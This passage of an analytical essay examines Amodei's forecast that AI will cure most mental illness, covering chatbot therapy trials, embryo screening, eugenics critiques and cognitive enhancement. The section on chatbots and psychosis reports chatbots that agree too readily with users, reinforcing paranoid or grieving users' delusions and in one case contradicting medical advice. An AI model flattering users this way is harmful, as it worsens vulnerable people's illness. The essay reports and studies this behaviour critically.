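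Those percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway. Depression scores fell by about 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 among people on the waiting list, so roughly two-fifths of the improvement probably had nothing to do with Therabot. Staff also supervised Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate replies.

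A larger trial, described in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, followed in 2026. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.15 points more than the waiting list on a 21-point scale, and depression by 1.99 points more on a 27-point scale. Most of this benefit remained three months later, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Kai had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress disorder, one of the illnesses that Amodei expects to become curable.

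Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. But its lead over the waiting list was almost the same, so the group therapy can hardly have reduced anxiety and was a weak comparison. On depression, HCPLive reports that Kai did no better than group therapy after statistical adjustment. Shoshani is the chief psychologist of the company behind Kai, and a human support team was on call day and night.

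Pooled results are less encouraging. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The chatbots reduced depression by about 0.2 standard deviations, but this effect was not statistically significant under a stricter test, and they had no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. Antidepressants have a slightly larger effect when compared with a placebo, which is harder to beat than a waiting list.

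It is also unclear how much the therapy in these chatbots matters. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in 185 adults. Both chatbots reduced depression, and the specialised one was not significantly better than ChatGPT. Perhaps ChatGPT is already a decent therapist, or people feel better after regular conversation of almost any kind, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

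These early systems are far weaker than the powerful AI Amodei has in mind. But to cure most mental illness, even powerful AI would have to invent much better methods than human therapists use. Pim Cuijpers and colleagues found in 2021 that 41% of people who received psychotherapy for depression saw their symptoms fall by at least half, compared with 17% of those who received usual care. An AI that only matched these therapists would still do enormous good if it were available to everyone, because most people with a mental illness get no therapy.

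Therabot also shows that careful testing is slow even when it involves no new biology. Its developers began work in 2019, but Valley News (2026) reported in August that it was still available only in research studies and that Heinz could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market. Many apps are already sold as AI therapists without such trials.

### Chatbots and psychosis

Millions of people already confide in general-purpose chatbots, and some have become seriously ill while doing so. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chatbot could make a delusion worse. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right, so chatbots learn to agree too readily. A user who voices a paranoid idea may get a confident, sympathetic reply that supports it. The user becomes more convinced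 and writes more about it, and the chatbot adapts to that as well. An isolated user may have nobody to challenge the idea.

To test this, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot. Across 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that the loop can occur between language models, but it provides little evidence about people. Dohnány and colleagues also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

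*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case and includes the chat logs. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication but returned three months later, after she had stopped taking it.

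She had also gone without sleep, was taking a prescription stimulant and had a history of depression, any of which might have contributed. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped her first delusions form, but note that her second episode arose largely without its encouragement. By then, she was using GPT-5, a newer model that she found much harder to manipulate.

Doctors rarely record cases of psychosis linked to chatbots. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 of whom were having their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in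 only three. The true number of cases is probably higher, since doctors don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. The study also cannot show that chatbots caused the psychosis or made it worse.

Chatbots may also interfere with treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The AI coach in Amodei's essay could do more such harm if it agreed too readily, because it would know its user well and might talk with them for years. None of the therapy trials lasted long enough to test the effects of such long use.

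Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause of the 26-year-old's illness. But in a letter responding to the case, Jutla argues that AI companies bear more responsibility than Pierre and colleagues suggest. Pierre's team had proposed teaching users more about AI, but Jutla points out that the woman already understood the technology well, and that companies encourage people to see chatbots as superhuman. Jutla cites, among other examples, the phrase "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" from Amodei's essay.

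Amodei was describing a future system, not the chatbot this woman used, and there is no sign that she had read him. But people who hear such descriptions may confuse that future system with current chatbots. Pierre and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in a chatbot depended more on how intelligent they thought it was than on how human it seemed.

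## What would count as a cure, and as mental freedom

Whether the forecast comes true will depend partly on what people count as a cure. Amodei uses the word loosely. His central claim is "cure or prevention", but he then explains "cured" by saying that illnesses such as depression and schizophrenia can be "very effectively treated", which a patient would experience differently from a cure. His summary is also softer than his central claim.

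### Cure, remission, treatment and prevention

A cure ends an illness for good, so the person stays well after treatment stops, as most people do after antibiotics for pneumonia. Remission means the symptoms have fallen below a set level, though they may return. A treatment can be very effective and still work only while the person takes it, as insulin does for diabetes. Prevention means the illness never begins.

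Antidepressants mostly treat depression without curing it. In 2021, Gemma Lewis and colleagues reported a trial of 478 British patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to stop. Many were in remission, but few doctors would have called them cured. Half the patients stayed on their drug, and the other half gradually switched to a placebo. Within a year, 56% of those who switched had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who stayed on the drug.

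The gap is wider in schizophrenia. Stefan Leucht and colleagues pooled 65 trials in 2012 and found that 27% of patients on antipsychotics relapsed within a year, compared with 64% on placebo. Steven Hyman, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes in *The Biology of Mental Disorders* (2023) that the benefits typically wane over the years, and that the drugs do nothing for the loss of motivation and mental sharpness that disables patients most. Even if a drug ended every hallucination, many of the people who took it would still be unable to work.

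Methadone for heroin addiction is one of the most effective treatments in psychiatry, but it isn't a cure, because patients who do well on it are still dependent on an opioid. Luis Sordo and colleagues found in 2017 that about 11 in 1,000 patients died per year while on methadone, compared with 36 in 1,000 after leaving treatment.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is the most hopeful of the four. Patricia Resick and colleagues followed up women who had received one of two talking therapies after being raped. Five to ten years later, about four in five no longer had PTSD, which is close to a cure. Veterans do worse. In a 2015 review, about two-thirds still had the diagnosis after the same therapies. Even so, therapists can apparently cure some people without anyone knowing what went wrong in their neurons.

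The forecast is extremely ambitious, and hard to confirm within ten years, if "cured" means that most people with these illnesses stay well for years without treatment. It is much easier to believe if most people only need to have few symptoms while they continue treatment.

### One illness or many

Amodei attributes most mental illness to a mix of faulty biochemistry and faulty networks. Hyman also looks for causes in the brain, but doubts that psychiatric diagnoses correspond to particular faults. Psychiatrists lack laboratory tests for these illnesses, so they define them by symptoms. The American manual that established this approach in 1980 divided mental illness into 265 categories, each supposedly distinct from the others and from health.

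Hyman thinks these categories are too broad because they group people with different underlying problems. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients can have only one symptom in common. He also thinks the categories are too narrow, since a single underlying problem often leads to several diagnoses for one patient. Genetic studies suggest the same. Frach, David and colleagues (2026) note in *Polygenic scores in psychiatric research and clinical practice* that one type of bipolar disorder is genetically closer to schizophrenia and the other to depression.

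A cure for depression might therefore be a dozen treatments, each for a different group of patients, and researchers would first have to work out who belongs in each group. But one treatment can help with several diagnoses. Antipsychotics, for example, reduce hallucinations in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and Alzheimer's disease.

Hyman also thinks mental disorders may be more like high blood pressure than influenza, with no sharp line between illness and health. Doctors control high blood pressure and rarely talk about curing it. If depression is similar, Amodei's weaker phrase, "very effectively treated", describes a more sensible goal than a cure.

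Other accounts put more weight on how people live. Frach and colleagues list poverty and childhood trauma among the risk factors that many psychiatric conditions share. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 12% relapsed, even briefly, within three years of coming home. Few of them received treatment. Leaving the war and cheap heroin behind probably helped them more than treatment could have.

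Social causes act through the brain, so a drug could help someone whose depression began when she lost her home. But it would be odd to call her cured if she needed the drug because she was still homeless. Amodei covers poverty in a separate section and doesn't list reducing it among his four routes to better mental health.

### Structural conditions

Amodei's main example of a structural condition is psychopathy, which he links to brain regions that are smaller or less developed, probably from the start of life. He suggests that AI might find a way to put an adult brain into "an earlier or more plastic state", in which experience can rewire it more easily.

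Animal experiments give this idea some support. Young animals go through critical periods, when experience shapes a particular brain circuit far more easily than it can later. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues reopened one of these periods in adult rats by dissolving the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. When they closed one of a rat's eyes, its visual cortex came to respond more to the open eye, as a young rat's would. Gül Dölen's laboratory reported in 2023 that several psychedelic drugs reopened a period in which mice learn to enjoy company.

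The evidence in people is much weaker. A small study in 2013 suggested that valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, helped young men learn to name musical notes by ear, a skill that people normally pick up only in childhood. The antidepressant fluoxetine restores some visual plasticity in adult rats, but in a trial of 42 adults with a lazy eye, it worked no better than placebo.

Reshaping a personality would be far harder than correcting a lazy eye. A drug that makes the brain's circuits easier to change doesn't determine how they change, so doctors would also have to know what experience to provide. They would have to protect the patient's memories and skills too, which the stability of the adult brain helps preserve.

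Psychopathy may also be less fixed than Amodei supposes. Scientific American's *What If We Could Treat Psychopathy in Childhood?* reports that adults are extremely difficult to treat, but that about half of children with callous and unemotional traits never become psychopaths. Eva Kimonis, a psychologist in Australia, worked with 45 families whose children, aged three to seven, had serious callous and unemotional traits. In 21 weekly sessions, a therapist watched through a one-way mirror and coached the parent through a headset. Children whose traits seemed mainly genetic kept their gains, while those whose traits had followed trauma or maltreatment slipped back. This result counts against the assumption that inborn traits are the hardest to change, but the study compared two groups of treated children, so it can't show how many would have improved without treatment.

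Amodei also includes "low-functioning autism" and intellectual disabilities among the problems that give hundreds of millions of people a very low quality of life. Many autistic people reject the idea of a cure. Jim Sinclair, an autistic activist, argued in the 1993 essay "Don't Mourn for Us" that autism colours every thought and experience, so parents who wish for a cure are wishing for a different child. *Why Won't Eugenics Ever Go Away*, an essay by an autistic writer, names Amodei among technology leaders whose talk of eradicating mental illness and optimising society recalls eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. But the essay is mostly about AI taking people's jobs and doesn't discuss what Amodei wrote about autism.

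In a book discussed by the US Social Science Research Council, Rua Williams criticizes technology companies more broadly for what Williams calls the "Disability Diversion". Developers justify a product by claiming it will help disabled people, without designing it around what those people need or want.

Amodei did write "low-functioning", and some autistic people injure themselves, need lifelong care and never learn to speak. Many of their parents badly want better treatments. The most fluent opponents of a cure are rarely the most severely affected people, who may be unable to say what they would choose. But doctors could treat self-injury, seizures or severe anxiety without trying to remove a person's autism, and fewer people would object to that.

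Intellectual disability has many causes, and medicine already prevents some cases. Babies with phenylketonuria can't break down part of the protein in their food, which damages their brains. A blood test at birth and a strict diet prevent most of the harm, and this is hardly controversial. Changing the brain of an adult with Down's syndrome, who already has a character and a life, would need a much stronger justification, starting with that person's consent.

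### Screening embryos

Amodei expects embryo screening to prevent most mental illness. This screening relies on polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants. A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have several embryos scored and choose the one with the lowest risk.

The scores predict little about any one person. Frach and colleagues report that people in the top 1% of schizophrenia scores have a lifetime risk of 4 to 6%, compared with about 1% in the general population, so at least 94% of them will never develop the disorder. Scores differ less between siblings than between strangers, which gives a couple less to choose from. They are also less accurate for people without European ancestry.

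Nobody has followed screened embryos into adulthood, so researchers estimate the benefit with models. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, use a model in which genetic and other influences make up each person's liability to a disease, and people above a threshold become ill. Earlier studies with this model found that screening could cut the risk of schizophrenia by up to 50% under ideal conditions. Klausner and colleagues show that such estimates were too high because they assumed that any embryo a couple chose would be born. If each embryo has a 40% chance of being born, five embryos amount to two potential births on average. By the model's formulas, choosing the better of two would cut a 1% risk of disease by about a third, provided the genetic score explained a tenth of the variation in liability.

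Even a large relative reduction in risk prevents few cases when the risk is already low. The number of births needed to avoid one case is 1 divided by the absolute reduction in risk, as these invented examples show.

| Risk without screening | Relative cut | Risk with screening | Births per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 500 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.6% | 250 |
| 10%, as in some affected families | 40% | 6% | 25 |

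Screening is therefore much more useful to a family with a history of schizophrenia than to the average couple. At present, it would also prevent few of a country's cases. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6% of the total. If screening had cut the risk for all those children from 1% to 0.6%, it would have prevented about 384 of the roughly 37,000 future cases expected among everyone born that year. To prevent most cases, the scores would have to be far better and most people would have to conceive through IVF.

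Timing is an even bigger problem for the forecast. A child born on the first day of Amodei's ten years would be ten at the end, and schizophrenia usually begins in the late teens or twenties. Screening could affect conditions that appear in early childhood, such as autism, but any fall in adult mental illness within the ten years would have to come from treating people who are already alive.

Amodei himself warns that parents might unknowingly select against good traits that share genes with an illness, though he adds that recent studies suggest these genetic links may have been overstated. Hyman, who is more worried, writes that selecting against bipolar disorder, anorexia or autism may also select against creativity or academic success, and that nobody can yet judge how likely this is.

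Klausner and colleagues list Genomic Prediction, Orchid Health and Herasight among the companies that sell the tests anyway, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that embryo screening is increasingly popular even among couples without known disease genes. Germany bans the use of polygenic scores to choose embryos. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that the practice isn't standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready.

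### The charge of eugenics

Within days of the essay's publication, Benjamin Riley, who writes the newsletter Cognitive Resonance, attacked it in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (2024). He mocks the scale of the essay's promises, including the cure of most mental illness, and says he laughed maniacally at the passage on escaping ageing. He also thinks the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" treats intellectual life in capitalist terms.

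Amodei proposes nothing compulsory, unlike the governments that sterilised people they considered unfit. He expects screening to be controversial and guesses that most people would support it for severe mental illness. But voluntary screening can still be called eugenics. Hyman describes commercial embryo selection as a return of eugenics in a "liberal (noncoercive) guise". He fears that advertising tests to screen out autistic or depressive traits will increase the stigma for people who have those traits, some of whom value them as part of who they are. He doesn't oppose all screening for disease, but wants much fuller discussion first.

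Choosing another embryo to avoid schizophrenia means that a different child is born, so this kind of prevention doesn't protect a particular child the way a vaccine does. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Undark reports that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics made a related point about editing embryos, which it said are possible people, not actual ones.

There is still a good case for letting parents choose. Schizophrenia can make life miserable and shortens it by about 15 years on average. Couples already having IVF must pick an embryo somehow, and picking at random is not obviously kinder. In a 2024 survey of American adults, about seven in ten approved of screening embryos for psychiatric conditions, which fits Amodei's guess. About half as many approved of screening for behavioural traits. The medical psychologist Sam Riedijk warned Undark that answers to such surveys can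 depend on how researchers frame the question.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should select the child who can be expected to have the best life, which would turn embryo screening from an option into a duty. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, fears that shift. He told Undark that many parents might use embryo editing reluctantly because it would seem the responsible thing to do. Screening for a severe illness in a high-risk family is easy to defend, but the case weakens as the risk falls and the trait gets milder.

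### Cognitive and mental freedom

Amodei's other two hopes, relief from everyday problems and more frequent moments of insight, love or peace, concern people who aren't ill.

The drugs he mentions for alertness and focus do little for healthy people who aren't sleep-deprived. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials in 2020 and found that modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved mental performance by about 0.12 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, had a slightly larger effect of 0.21 standard deviations.

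Feeling sharper can also be misleading. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a puzzle that involved packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. When participants took modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine, they worked harder but made worse choices. Chemists developed these drugs to treat illnesses, so better ones for healthy people may well exist, as Amodei expects. But healthy people have less to gain from a drug, so its side effects would have to be very mild.

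Drugs can already produce some of the extraordinary experiences Amodei describes. Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 36 healthy volunteers, most of them religious or spiritual. Fourteen months later, more than half still ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. Nearly a third of the volunteers had felt strong fear during it. Nobody knows whether these experiences would mean as much if people had them every week.

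Some philosophers object that feelings produced this way would not be authentic. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Similarly, someone who takes a drug to feel at peace while their marriage is failing may miss the chance to save it.

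The usual reply is that a drug can make people more like themselves. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients in the 1990s who felt they had become their true selves on Prozac. The philosopher David DeGrazia argued that people may also choose to become someone new, as they do through therapy or religion. This reply is more convincing for chronic anxiety, which stops people from doing what they want, than for love, which is supposed to be about the other person.

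Social pressure is a more practical worry. If half the lawyers at a firm take a drug that lets them concentrate for 14 hours, the other half may have to take it too, and nobody gains an advantage. Employers might prefer workers who never get angry, and parents might prefer calmer children. Amodei's phrase "cognitive and mental freedom" implies that each person chooses, but he doesn't say how anyone would protect the freedom to refuse. Laws could stop employers from requiring such drugs, but workers could still feel pressure to take them to keep up with colleagues.

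Amodei also suspects that better mental health would ease many other problems, "including ones that seem political or economic". The economic part is plausible. The World Health Organization estimates that the world loses 12 billion working days a year to depression and anxiety, and people who recover can often work again.

The political part is much weaker. Depressed people are less likely to vote, so treating them might bring more people into politics. But mentally healthy people also disagree about taxes, borders and religion, and start wars. Jeffrey Swanson, who studies violence and mental illness, estimates that curing schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression would reduce violence in the United States by only about 4%.

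Treating political conflict as a health problem can also be dangerous. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals. Amodei doesn't suggest this, but he lists a quick temper among the everyday problems to solve, and anger at injustice has started many political reforms.
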